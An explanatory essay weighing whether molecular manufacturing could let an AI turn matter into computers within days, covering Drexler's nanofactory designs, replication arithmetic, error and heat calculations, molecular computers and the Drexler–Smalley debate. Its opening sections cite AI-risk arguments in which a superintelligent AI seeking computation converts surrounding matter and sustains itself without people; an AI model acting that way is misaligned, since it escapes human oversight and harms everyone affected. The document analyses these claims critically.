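# Is molecular manufacturing a feasible way to turn matter into computers quickly?

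## The claim and what it depends on

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making products with machines that move reactive molecules to chosen positions, where they bond. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in a 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, and worked through the physics at length in 1992. Nobody has built such machines, but several arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the assumption that a capable enough AI would build them soon and use them to produce computers in enormous quantities.

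The claim is that an AI seeking more computation could convert the matter around it into computers within days to months. It would need only a first set of molecular machines, because those machines would build more of themselves, and the growing population would then build the computers.

The rival answer is that more computation requires more chips, and therefore more chip plants, mines and power stations, and building those takes years however clever the AI is.

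An early version of the claim appears in a chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He and Nate Soares restate it in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They picture tiny factories that double in number every hour and join up to build larger things such as power plants. Their best guess is that a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could manage this, since the engineering looks to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge", but they grant that something physically possible may still be beyond the first AIs that outthink people.

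Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, expects molecular nanotechnology to arrive "a year or two" after AI systems take over the work of invention. The research group Epoch AI quotes that forecast in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) and finds the argument incomplete, because people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult a given technology is to develop.

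Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* gives the rival answer in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who foresees self-replicating robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert. It argues that nobody can raise the output of one advanced product without also raising the output of every component that goes into it. Cotra herself, in an essay of January 2026, lists what this would require for today's hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns using light), put up buildings for the finished chips and then power them. She writes in the same essay that AIs might "perhaps eventually" develop microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from carbon and oxygen. The two answers could therefore both be right, with conventional factories coming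 first and microscopic machines later.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could sustain and expand themselves without people, by either route. Lee's median forecast is fifty years.

### Atoms, bonds and heat

Ordinary matter consists of atoms, each about a third of a nanometre across, according to Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, so about three million atoms in a row would span a millimetre. A material's properties depend on which atoms it contains and how they connect. Pencil graphite and diamond, for example, are both carbon, but their atoms connect differently. This is the intuition behind turning matter into computers.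 However, rearranging atoms never changes one element into another, so the starting matter must already contain the elements the computer needs.

The strongest common connection between atoms in living things, plastics and diamond is the covalent bond, in which two atoms share electrons. Breaking one between two carbon atoms takes about half an attojoule (half a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Much weaker attractions also act between molecules that share no electrons. Proteins stay folded in their working shape mostly because of these attractions, which If Anyone Builds It puts at a tenth of the strength of a covalent bond at best, and possibly a thousandth. Drexler's designs avoid the softness of proteins by using diamondoid, a family of stiff, densely bonded solids, such as diamond, that consist mostly of carbon.

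Stiffness matters because atoms jostle about at any temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this thermal motion has a typical energy of 0.004 attojoules, less than a hundredth of what it takes to break the carbon bond, so a diamond stays intact. But the same motion will make a slender arm of a few thousand atoms sway. If the arm's tip sways by as much as the distance between neighbouring atoms, whatever it carries may bond to the wrong atom.

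Ordinary chemistry uses the jostling of molecules. Molecules in a flask wander and collide, and occasionally they collide hard enough, and at the right angle, to get over the energy barrier to breaking old bonds and forming new ones. A catalyst lowers this barrier and comes out of the reaction unchanged. Enzymes, the catalysts in living cells, are nearly all proteins. Chemists can achieve a great deal by choosing the ingredients, temperature and catalyst, but they can't send one particular molecule to one particular spot.

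Mechanosynthesis would form or break chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to placing single LEGO bricks. In their comparison, bulk chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks until some click together, and a cell making protein is like joining ready-made sets by hand. The comparison is helpful but understates the difficulty, because a molecule, unlike a brick, can react with whatever is holding it.

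### From one tool to a factory

The closest existing instrument to a machine for mechanosynthesis is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which images and alters surfaces atom by atom, using an electric current between the surface and a probe held very close to it. Mechanosynthesis also requires a molecular tool at the probe's tip. This is a molecule designed to carry a reactive group and to add atoms to a target or remove them from it.

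An assembler is a proposed molecular-scale device that would build whole structures by mechanosynthesis. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle compare it to an industrial robot that holds reactive groups and controls when and where they meet, and to the ribosome, the part of a cell that follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins. A nanofactory is a later, more modest proposal for an enclosed factory in which vast numbers of fixed molecular machines would build large products, including more nanofactories. Its feedstock, or raw material, would be simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

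How much one should believe depends partly on which device is meant. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, written after interviews with Drexler and several other researchers, reported in June 2015 that Drexler considers his analysis of free-moving assemblers less certain than his analysis of factories. He does not claim that either could make every possible object.

A replicator is any machine or organism that can copy itself from materials it takes in. Assemblers and nanofactories would both be replicators if they worked. Many algae are replicators a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that run on sunlight and double in number in ten to twenty hours. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example, which shows that self-copying machinery can be small, fast and fed on common substances, but not that anyone can build it out of diamond or make it produce processors. Epoch AI makes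 a similar objection to arguments from fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. The flies show that physical things can multiply quickly, but they are weak evidence about what an AI could build.

### Why factories that build factories grow so fast

An ordinary factory produces goods at a steady rate, but a factory that builds copies of itself speeds up production, because each copy also starts building. If the number of factories doubles each round, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes the hope that building a single nanofactory would lead to a vast army of them.

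The arithmetic is short. Call the starting capacity m, the target capacity M, and the doubling time T, which is the time a growing production system needs to double its capacity. After n doublings the capacity is m × 2ⁿ. Setting this equal to M gives n = log₂(M/m), and multiplying by the length of each doubling gives the total time:

t = T × log₂(M/m)

Growing one kilogram of machinery into a thousand tonnes is a millionfold increase, which takes 20 doublings because the base-2 logarithm of a million is just under 20. That would take less than a day if the machinery doubled every hour, but 20 years if it doubled every year. A target a thousand times larger would add only ten more doublings, which is why people who make the claim worry so little about how much matter there is to convert. The time needed depends almost entirely on the doubling time, T, and the two answers can use the same formula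 with values of T that differ by a factor of thousands.

The formula counts time only from when a working system of capacity m exists, so it leaves out the time spent inventing that system. It also assumes that T stays fixed, which requires the system to get everything it needs at an ever-increasing rate. Closure, the share of its own parts that a production system can make for itself, therefore matters. If a robot factory makes everything in a robot except the motors, then once any stockpile is gone it can't produce robots faster than someone else produces motors, however short its calculated doubling time. The objection in Nautilus is essentially about closure, since industry as a whole may make all its own parts but no single plant comes close. Today the system also needs people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors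 would sit idle, and the same has held for every other major sector. A nanofactory would avoid depending on outside parts and labor only if it really could make all of itself from simple molecules.

### Five conditions

For the claim to hold, five things must be true:

1. Single reactions work: a machine can form or break a chosen bond at a chosen place.
2. The reactions work reliably enough to chain into long sequences.
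3. People or AIs can build machines that make their own parts.
4. The available feedstock and energy suffice.
5. The development itself is quick.

*Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, has separate chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and damage, mechanosynthesis, manufacturing systems, and possible development paths. The separation is sensible because solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Molecular manufacturing also raises four distinct questions: what physics permits, what someone has already done, how long the rest would take to develop, and how fast production could grow afterwards. People often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another.

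A well-known experiment shows that success with single operations can be a long way from fast manufacturing. In 1989, researchers at IBM used an STM to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, which showed that individual atoms could be picked out and placed. But only weak attraction held the xenon in place, so the experiment formed no covalent bonds, and nobody has built an assembler in the decades since. Control of single molecules keeps improving. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. This could make working with the probe much less tedious, but mechanosynthesis also requires the right bond to form once the molecule is in place.

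The bond also has to form nearly every time. The yield of a reaction is the share of attempts that give the intended product, and yields multiply along a chain. Drexler's design for a planetary gear contains about 3,500 atoms. If each atom took one step and each step had a yield of 99.9 per cent, about three gears in a hundred would be free of faults. For half of them to be free of faults, the yield would have to reach 99.98 per cent. A machine that could detect and repair its mistakes would do much better, but checking takes time and extra machinery. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined Drexler's calculations. GiveWell reports that it identified no specific technical flaw in them. The committee still concluded that no one could reliably predict the error rates or operating speeds that such systems would eventually reach.

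Even if the gears work, somebody must still get from parts made with existing instruments to machines that can make their own parts, a process called bootstrapping. An STM is a bench-top instrument made by conventional industry, and using it to add atoms one at a time doesn't help make a second STM. Drexler prefers a route that starts without the microscope. In notes of a conversation published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), he describes starting with devices made of biological molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, using those to build more capable devices, and eventually reaching nanofactories that work dry. The physicist Richard Jones told GiveWell that he doubted the step from soft machines to hard ones. Supporters also acknowledge that the gap is large. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid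 Nanofactories* opens with the statement that "a great many technical challenges" stand in the way of even demonstrating feasibility.

Feedstock and energy may be easy to supply to one nanofactory on a desk, with purified molecules and a power socket. They are harder to get from surrounding matter, which is mostly rock, water and air, because oxygen already binds much of the useful material tightly. Separating a kilogram of carbon from the oxygen in carbon dioxide takes about 33 megajoules, the same energy that the carbon would give off in burning. A square metre of ground receives roughly 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, so even machines that wasted none of it would need almost two days to extract a kilogram of carbon per square metre. A population of machines running on sunlight might therefore double every hour while it was sparse, but not once it became dense.

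The claim also depends on how long it takes to build the first machine. Nobody disputes that AI could think much faster than human engineers, but it is unclear how much of the work consists of thinking. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* offers the analogy of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast enough mind would also reduce the time spent on experiments, which corresponds to the hour in the shop, by extracting more from old data and running many tests in parallel. How much time this would save depends on the experiments, and few people have done any for mechanosynthesis.

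The specialists GiveWell consulted in 2015 disagreed about timing, even leaving AI aside. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a form of the technology powerful enough to change society might take less than a decade to develop, given substantial money and agreement on a path. Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. To make progress on the question, Epoch AI suggests defining one technology exactly, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. In July 2026 its staff could think of only one person who had publicly done this for any technology, and he had done it for solar power.

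## Drexler's 1992 nanofactory and its computers

The design in Drexler's *Nanosystems* comes close to the exactly defined technology that Epoch AI asks for. Drexler specifies its size, speed, feedstock and power, so other people can check the arithmetic. He opens the book with a list of devices and capabilities that "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable". Rintamaki (2024), who wants to do the missing experiments himself, reviews each entry on the list in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*.

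Drexler's three most important figures are all calculated. A molecular device would perform more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second. A system of such devices would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. Production systems would also double their capital stock, meaning all their productive machinery, in under 10,000 seconds. Nobody has built the factory or any of its main parts.

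### From feedstock to finished product

Drexler's worked example is a factory weighing about a kilogram that makes objects about 20 centimetres across. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes a kilogram of product in about an hour, well under the 10,000 seconds on the list.

The nanofactory first sorts molecules. A receptor, which is a pocket shaped to hold one kind of molecule, picks that molecule out of the solution and releases it on the other side of a wall. Some wrong molecules will get through, so Drexler arranges receptors in cascades, where each receptor purifies the output of the one before it. The space inside the wall is a vacuum because the tools further on are so reactive that they would bond to almost any stray molecule that touched them.

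Molecular mills do most of the chemistry. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a book by Freitas, describes them as tiny belts running over rollers, with devices on the belts that hold reactive molecules. Where two belts meet, the rollers press a molecule on one belt against a half-built part on the other, and a bond forms. Each mill only repeats one reaction, so it needs no instructions. Together, the mills make a variety of blocks 0.1 to 1 micrometre wide (100 to 1,000 nanometres).

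Programmable arms then do the next stage of assembly. They mostly join finished blocks, though they can also place single molecules when a part is too unusual to justify its own mill. Each arm has about four million atoms and is about 100 nanometres long, and Drexler designed it to be short and thick so that it would bend less. In his popular description, a spent tool travels back down a tube inside the arm and a fresh one comes up to replace it. Sending separate instructions to every arm would be impractical, but *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes how one acoustic, electrical or chemical signal could make many arms perform the same move.

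The rest is convergent assembly, in which small blocks form larger blocks, and those form still larger ones, until the object is finished. Drexler's factory does this in ten stages. Merkle later proposed a simpler layout that joins eight cubes into one cube of twice the width, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates that it would take about 30 stages to get from one-nanometre blocks to a one-metre product. So many stages need not make assembly slow, because smaller machines move faster. If each stage takes half as long as the next stage up, because its blocks are half as wide, the total time is less than twice that of the last stage, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never reaches 2.

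### Placing atoms in spite of heat

Heat keeps the arm's tip moving, and the amount of movement follows from a short calculation. Treat the arm as a spring with stiffness k_s, measured in newtons per metre (N/m). Pushing its tip sideways by a distance x takes an energy of ½k_s x². Heat supplies an average energy of ½kT in each direction of movement, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two energies equal gives the typical error:

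x = √(kT/k_s)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, and a stiffness of 10 N/m, x is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Quantum uncertainty also blurs the position, but AccessScience, an online science encyclopedia, describes thermal vibration as overwhelmingly more important for such parts at room temperature.

A typical error of 0.02 nanometres is harmless, but the tip sometimes strays further. The chance of a displacement that requires an energy E falls off roughly as e^(−E/kT). Suppose the nearest wrong site is 0.25 nanometres from the right one, so that the molecule reaches the wrong site if the tip moves more than half that distance. With a stiffness of 10 N/m, moving that far takes 19 times kT, and the chance is about six in a billion. The chance is about one in seven at 1 N/m, which is too high to be useful, and four in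 a hundred million billion at 20 N/m.

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 N/m reduces the typical error only from 0.020 to 0.014 nanometres, but it makes serious errors more than a hundred million times rarer. This is the main reason Drexler wants diamondoid. It also means that small modelling mistakes matter a great deal, since an arm half as stiff as expected would be enormously less reliable. Everything between the workpiece and the base of the arm, including the molecular tool, has to be stiff, because one floppy link would make the whole chain floppy.

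Chemistry can also raise or lower the error rate. If a wrong reaction needs more energy than the right one, the extra energy ΔE makes it rarer by the same kind of factor, e^(−ΔE/kT), so a designer can get reliability from a stiff arm, a selective reaction or both. The table shows the total energy difference needed for each error rate at 300 kelvin. The last column assumes one operation per atom in a solid diamond cube one micrometre wide, which has about 180 billion atoms.

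| Errors per operation | Energy difference needed (attojoules) | Expected faults in the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.08 | 1,800 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.14 | 0.0002 |

Drexler expects mature systems to reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per step. The energy needed for that is less than a third of what it takes to break a carbon–carbon bond, so the figure is not absurd. But the requirement applies to every competing reaction at every step. If a tool can react more easily in even one other way, such as with its own handle, that reaction determines the error rate for the step, however stiff the arm is.

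### Faults, spare machinery and cooling

Even an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per operation would leave faults in anything large. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at one operation per atom, about 50 billion atoms would be misplaced. In a popular account from 1991, Drexler gave an error rate of one in a trillion and wrote that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". At that rate, a kilogram of carbon would have about 50 trillion misplaced atoms. This is still a tiny fraction of the total, and a strong beam or a casing could tolerate it, but a large machine would have to keep working with some of its parts broken.

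Radiation will go on breaking bonds after the factory is finished, and Drexler's remedy is redundancy. *What is a Nanofactory?*, from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle started, describes how many small production lines feed each larger line, with some to spare, so that losing one doesn't stop the larger line. Even a little redundancy greatly reduces the risk of failure. If each line has a one per cent chance of failing and three lines can do the same job, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

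That calculation works only if the failures are independent and the factory detects them. Rintamaki thinks Drexler is too optimistic about detection. Drexler assumes that a faulty molecular machine will stop working quickly and obviously, because its parts are so small and move so fast. Rintamaki agrees with Yudkowsky that this overlooks slower, less visible failures. A mill that jams does little harm, but one that keeps running and makes blocks with one bond out of place can contaminate every product made at later stages. Rintamaki suggests internal sensors and long test runs, which would add parts and time that the headline figures don't include.

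Heat removal looks more manageable, at least for one factory. Drexler calculates that the one-kilogram system would give off 1.1 kilowatts, about as much as a small room heater. His coolant is a liquid carrying tiny particles of ice, packaged so that they don't freeze together. Melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without warming up. With ice making up 40 per cent of the volume, the mixture is 3.6 times as viscous as the plain liquid and each cubic metre absorbs 120 megajoules, so nine millilitres a second would cool the factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports the same idea for a later, cruder nanofactory design.

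The heat output grows in proportion to the mass of the machinery. A thousand tonnes of such factories would give off 1.1 gigawatts of heat, roughly equal to the electrical output of a large power station.

### Why the factory must build itself

A million operations a second sounds fast until one counts atoms. At one atom per operation, a single device working on a kilogram of carbon would need

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁹ seconds,

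or about 1.6 trillion years. Chris Phoenix makes the same point about a single gram in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, where the answer is more than a billion years. To finish the kilogram in 10,000 seconds, the work must be shared among 5 × 10¹⁵ devices.

In a talk to a workshop at the US Department of Energy, Drexler (2015) put the number of devices on the 100-nanometre scale at about 10¹⁵ per gram, so all 5 × 10¹⁵ would weigh around five grams. A laboratory that made one per second, far faster than any STM could, would need 160 million years to make them all. But if each device can make another in 10,000 seconds, one becomes about 5 × 10¹⁵ after 52 doublings, which takes six days.

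Drexler's argument therefore depends on replication. Without it, a machine working at his speeds would be a laboratory instrument that makes amounts of diamond too small to see. The one partial exception is ordinary chemistry, which can make trillions of identical molecules in a flask without any of them copying itself. Drexler's preferred first steps, which use proteins, take advantage of this. But those molecules are soft and modest in size, and the same chemistry doesn't produce stiff arms with four million atoms.

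A single arm couldn't begin the doubling. Each device in Drexler's factory does a specialized job, and only the full set can make all of its own parts. The doubling must therefore start with a complete set of receptors, mills, tools, arms, motors, vacuum walls and controls, all working at once. To get there, Drexler also sketched a much smaller "minimal" assembler, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which would build inside a sealed workspace. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, ten million times the rate for mature systems. This higher rate makes sense for so small a machine because, at one operation per atom, a copy would have 0.2 faults on average, and about four copies in five would have none.

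Even if everything ran a thousand times more slowly than Drexler calculated, the machinery would still double about every four months, so the growth argument would hold despite a big mistake about speed. But it fails if there is even one kind of tool that the machinery needs to copy itself and can't make.

### Computers of rods and links

Turning matter into computers requires both a factory and a computer design worth making. Drexler chose a mechanical computer because he could estimate the behaviour of a sliding rod with some confidence, whereas the quantum behaviour of electrons in very small circuits was hard to calculate in 1992. He argued only that a computer at least this good was possible, not that rods would outperform electronics.

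In rod logic, a stiff rod with knobs along its side slides between two positions that represent 0 and 1. In only one of these positions, a knob on the rod blocks a knob on a second rod that crosses it, so the second rod can't slide. The first rod therefore acts as a switch, and combinations of switches can carry out any logical operation. Oscillating drive rods act as the clock, pulling on the logic rods in turn.

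Drexler puts the volume of a rod logic gate at about ten cubic nanometres. Rintamaki roughly models a gate on a 2024 chip as a cube 24 nanometres wide, which would have about 1,400 times the volume. The rod gate would switch in a tenth of a nanosecond, slower than modern transistors, which take picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond). But it would use less energy, under 10⁻²¹ joules per switching operation compared with about 10⁻¹⁸ for present-day electronics.

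The list also includes a compact machine that performs 10²¹ instructions per second, and an efficiency of 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 100 kilowatts, exactly the heat Drexler says his coolant could remove from a cubic centimetre. The entries are therefore consistent with one another, although the coolant would have to flow through that volume at 0.8 litres per second. Rintamaki accepts the cooling calculation but couldn't find a full derivation of the efficiency figure, which he rates "plausible, but very vague".

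A gate can dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules only if it erases no information. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, known as the Landauer limit, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Computing without erasure is called reversible because each step keeps enough information to run backwards. The machine also recovers most of the energy it puts into moving its parts. Reversible computing is physically possible, but it needs differently designed circuits and extra storage for intermediate results.

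Friction is the other problem. Rintamaki reports that later research found more ways for nanomechanical computers to lose energy than Drexler had allowed for, and he expects electronics to remain ahead. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer that avoids most sliding and needs only two kinds of part, stiff bars and the pivots that connect them.

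Its basic device, the lock, consists of two hinged parallelograms joined by a bar. When either parallelogram leans over, it tilts the bar, which jams the other parallelogram upright. A second device, the balance, is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle. When a lock holds one end still, a push on the middle moves the other end.

Merkle and colleagues represent a bit with two links, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1. Incoming bits set the locks, then a clock pushes the balances, and the motion can travel only along the path the locks leave open. They show that this is enough to make a NAND gate, from which one can build every other logic gate. They also design a memory cell that holds a bit until the next clock signal copies it onward. The memory cell is surprising because the machine's parts all stay permanently connected, whereas earlier mechanical computers needed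 something like a clutch to keep stored values apart from new ones. Simulations suggest that a molecular version would use far less energy than conventional electronics, but the paper describes no working system of any size.

### A transistor with 7,694 atoms

Researchers can now apply the same kind of calculation to electronics. *Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (Merkle, Freitas and Allis, 2025) specifies the position of every atom in a transistor made entirely of carbon and hydrogen. In a field-effect transistor, the ordinary switch in a computer chip, the voltage on a gate controls whether current can pass through a channel. Here the channel is a thread of hexagonal diamond, insulated by a thicker sleeve of the same material. A carbon nanotube (a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms) wraps around the sleeve as the gate, and thinner nanotubes serve as wires. The device has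 7,694 atoms and a volume of 46.52 cubic nanometres.

The transistor's small size makes it very fast. About six electrons' worth of charge is enough to switch the gate, and Merkle and colleagues estimate a switching time of 100 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond). Each operation would release 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so a transistor running at full speed would give off ten microwatts. A cubic centimetre would hold 10¹⁸ transistors even if wiring took up more than nine-tenths of the space. Running at full speed, they would together release as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb every six seconds.

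They propose running the cube a million times more slowly. Heat is proportional to the square of the current, so they calculate that the power would fall by a factor of a trillion, to ten watts. The cube has so many transistors that it would still perform 10²⁵ switching operations per second.

The ten-watt figure needs particular caution because it allows only 10⁻²⁴ joules per operation, nearly 3,000 times less than the Landauer limit. It therefore depends again on reversible computing, as the paper acknowledges. An ordinary circuit would save hardly any energy per operation by running more slowly, because it charges each gate abruptly from a fixed voltage and loses around 10⁻¹⁸ joules however long it waits before the next operation. On ten watts, ordinary logic built from these transistors would manage about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a million times fewer than the headline figure.

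Leakage is another severe constraint. Ten watts shared among 10¹⁸ transistors is 10⁻¹⁷ watts each. At one volt, that allows an average current of only about 60 electrons per second per transistor, which would have to include all leakage through transistors that are switched off.

It isn't certain that the transistor would work. It needs between 0.8 and 1.3 volts to turn on, depending on the figure used for the nanotube wires, and the standard figure for diamond implies that the insulation would break down at 0.86 to 1.2 volts. Although the favourable figures leave a comfortable margin, the unfavourable ones imply that the insulation would fail before the transistor turned on. The paper argues, reasonably, that breakdown in ordinary devices starts at defects, which this device would not have, but it concedes that the question needs more work. Doubling the voltage rating would take roughly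 eight times as many atoms.

The calculations also revealed a possible fault, in which electrons from the insulator could slip into the channel and fill the vacancies that are supposed to carry the current. A first estimate suggests this would be rare. Damian Allis, one of the three designers, discusses the problem in *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025), a commentary on his website, Somewhereville. He calls it very difficult at the design stage and worse once heat is included. He notes that faster approximate methods now make it practical to model structures of this size. For one test piece, the detailed method took 115 hours to calculate a single energy, while the approximate one found the piece's stable shape in an hour and a half. Allis also warns that no such method is the same as reality, and writes that "we're a looooong way away from making something like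 this".

The computers are therefore a less serious obstacle than the factory. Even the pessimistic version of the sugar-cube-sized computer would be remarkable, and a nanofactory limited to present-day circuit designs would still transform the supply of computers. But none of these devices helps to build the first nanofactory, and making the transistor itself requires a way to put thousands of atoms in exactly the right places.

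### How far the calculations can be trusted

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. It aims to show that a machine with at least a certain performance is possible, without predicting the best machine or explaining how to build one immediately. When a quantity is uncertain, he picks a value unfavorable to the design, so that errors should more often lead him to reject a workable machine than to accept an unworkable one. In one factory calculation, for example, he cuts the speed of the components to a third to leave a margin.

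A Fourmilab review of one of Drexler's later books repeats his favourite precedent. By 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown that a multistage rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit without breaking any physical law or needing new materials. He did not know how to build the engines or the guidance, and no rocket reached orbit until 1957.

The comparison is fair up to a point. It supports believing that something is possible long before anyone can build it, but it doesn't support the idea that building it will be quick. Also, people in 1903 already knew that hydrogen burns in oxygen, whereas Drexler's factory needs many reactions that nobody had ever carried out by mechanical positioning. A margin of safety can't compensate if one of those reactions doesn't happen.

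*Nanosystems* discusses the chemistry at length, including types of reactive molecule, ways of removing and adding atoms, and several strategies for building diamond. Drexler covers several strategies because his argument needs only one of them to work. The book lacks a complete sequence for making a working part, with a tool for every step, a way to recharge each tool and a check on every unwanted reaction. Smalley's later criticism focused on whether such tools could exist, and Freitas and Merkle later worked out a set of them by calculation. A reader commenting on Richard Jones's Soft Machines post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* objects that the book was never only about diamond and lays the groundwork for other strongly bonded solids. Those other materials give Drexler more chances to be right, but each would need its own sequence.

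Reliability is an open question even among supporters. The Nanofactory Collaboration's list of unfinished tasks includes assessing whether the basic reactions are dependable enough to proceed without error checking. Drexler's arm gets much of its speed from not checking the result of each reaction. If it had to, it would need sensors and repair tools that the design doesn't have, and the factory would have to be able to make those as well.

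One critic expected the moving parts to stick, because small machines have a lot of surface for their volume. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* answers that designers have worked on this since 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry, and that Drexler analysed how to choose the symmetry of a bearing's two surfaces. If the atomic bumps on one surface don't line up with those on the other, the forces nearly cancel and the shaft turns easily. This is a good answer for a single perfect bearing, but Rintamaki worries about the whole factory, where losses in the motors, gearboxes and sensors compound. He notes that Drexler neglects resistance and friction when calculating the motors' power density. He also distrusts formulas that treat a part a few atoms thick as a smooth solid.

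Rintamaki concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the real machines would be slower and weaker than Drexler suggests. He puts the hour-long kilogram build "in a state of limbo" because nobody is anywhere near convergent assembly. He lists five milestones in order: mechanosynthesis of any kind, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers, and the first object large enough to see. In 2024 he counted only the first as achieved.

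The 2006 National Academy committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. Open Philanthropy reports that the committee found the work hard to evaluate because it fell outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things people can build fairly soon. The committee also knew of no verifiable experiments that would support a prediction in either direction, and it recommended funding some.

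## The Drexler–Smalley exchange, 2001 to 2003

The best-known attack on molecular manufacturing came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms). Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology, and he became a leading campaigner for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the programme that coordinates US government spending on the field. But he rejected the assembler. In 1997 he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that assemblers faced two problems, "fat fingers and sticky fingers".

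The disagreement grew more heated after April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine about self-replicating machines. Smalley worried that such warnings would turn the public against nanotechnology research. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* records that, in a government report on the field's effects on society, he called the machines "an impossible, childish fantasy".

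### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case to a wide audience in September 2001. His article, Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, asks in its subtitle how soon Drexler's robots will arrive, and replies that "the simple answer is never". Finney (2001) copied the main passages into a post on a mailing list. The fat fingers argument goes like this:

1. How an atom bonds depends on the exact positions of all the atoms near it.
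2. A machine that places one atom must therefore control the neighbouring atoms too.
3. Controlling each atom takes a separate manipulator, or finger.
4. Fingers consist of atoms themselves, and the reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, so the fingers won't fit.

Smalley concluded that no assembler could control its own chemistry. He is surely right that the necessary fingers would not fit. He thought an ordinary reaction involved five to fifteen atoms, so an assembler could need up to fifteen fingers, one for each atom. A cubic nanometre of diamond holds only about 180 atoms. Fifteen fingers in that space would have about a dozen atoms each, and they would leave no room for the reacting molecules.

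Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal later in 2001, and two of them, Freitas and Merkle, repeat its case in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They deny that each atom needs its own finger. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tip moves the other, as Ho and Lee had already done with an STM. Drexler later explained that the atoms in a molecule don't need Smalley's fingers to hold them because they are already bonded to their neighbours.

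Smalley's sticky fingers argument starts from the fact that the atoms of a finger will bond to whatever atom it carries. He infers that the finger will "often" be unable to release its load in the right place, then jumps to the conclusion that assemblers are impossible. But if release often fails, a designer has to find the cases where it succeeds. Freitas and Merkle reply that even many unworkable reactions don't rule out a large number of workable ones.

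Whether a tool can release an atom depends on which bond breaks first. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes a 1998 calculation by Walch and Merkle, in which a tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond. The carbon bonds to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface without an energy barrier. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees then breaks one part of the double bond, and pulling the tool away breaks the other, leaving the carbon on the surface. This answers the objection in principle, but in 2003 it was only a calculation.

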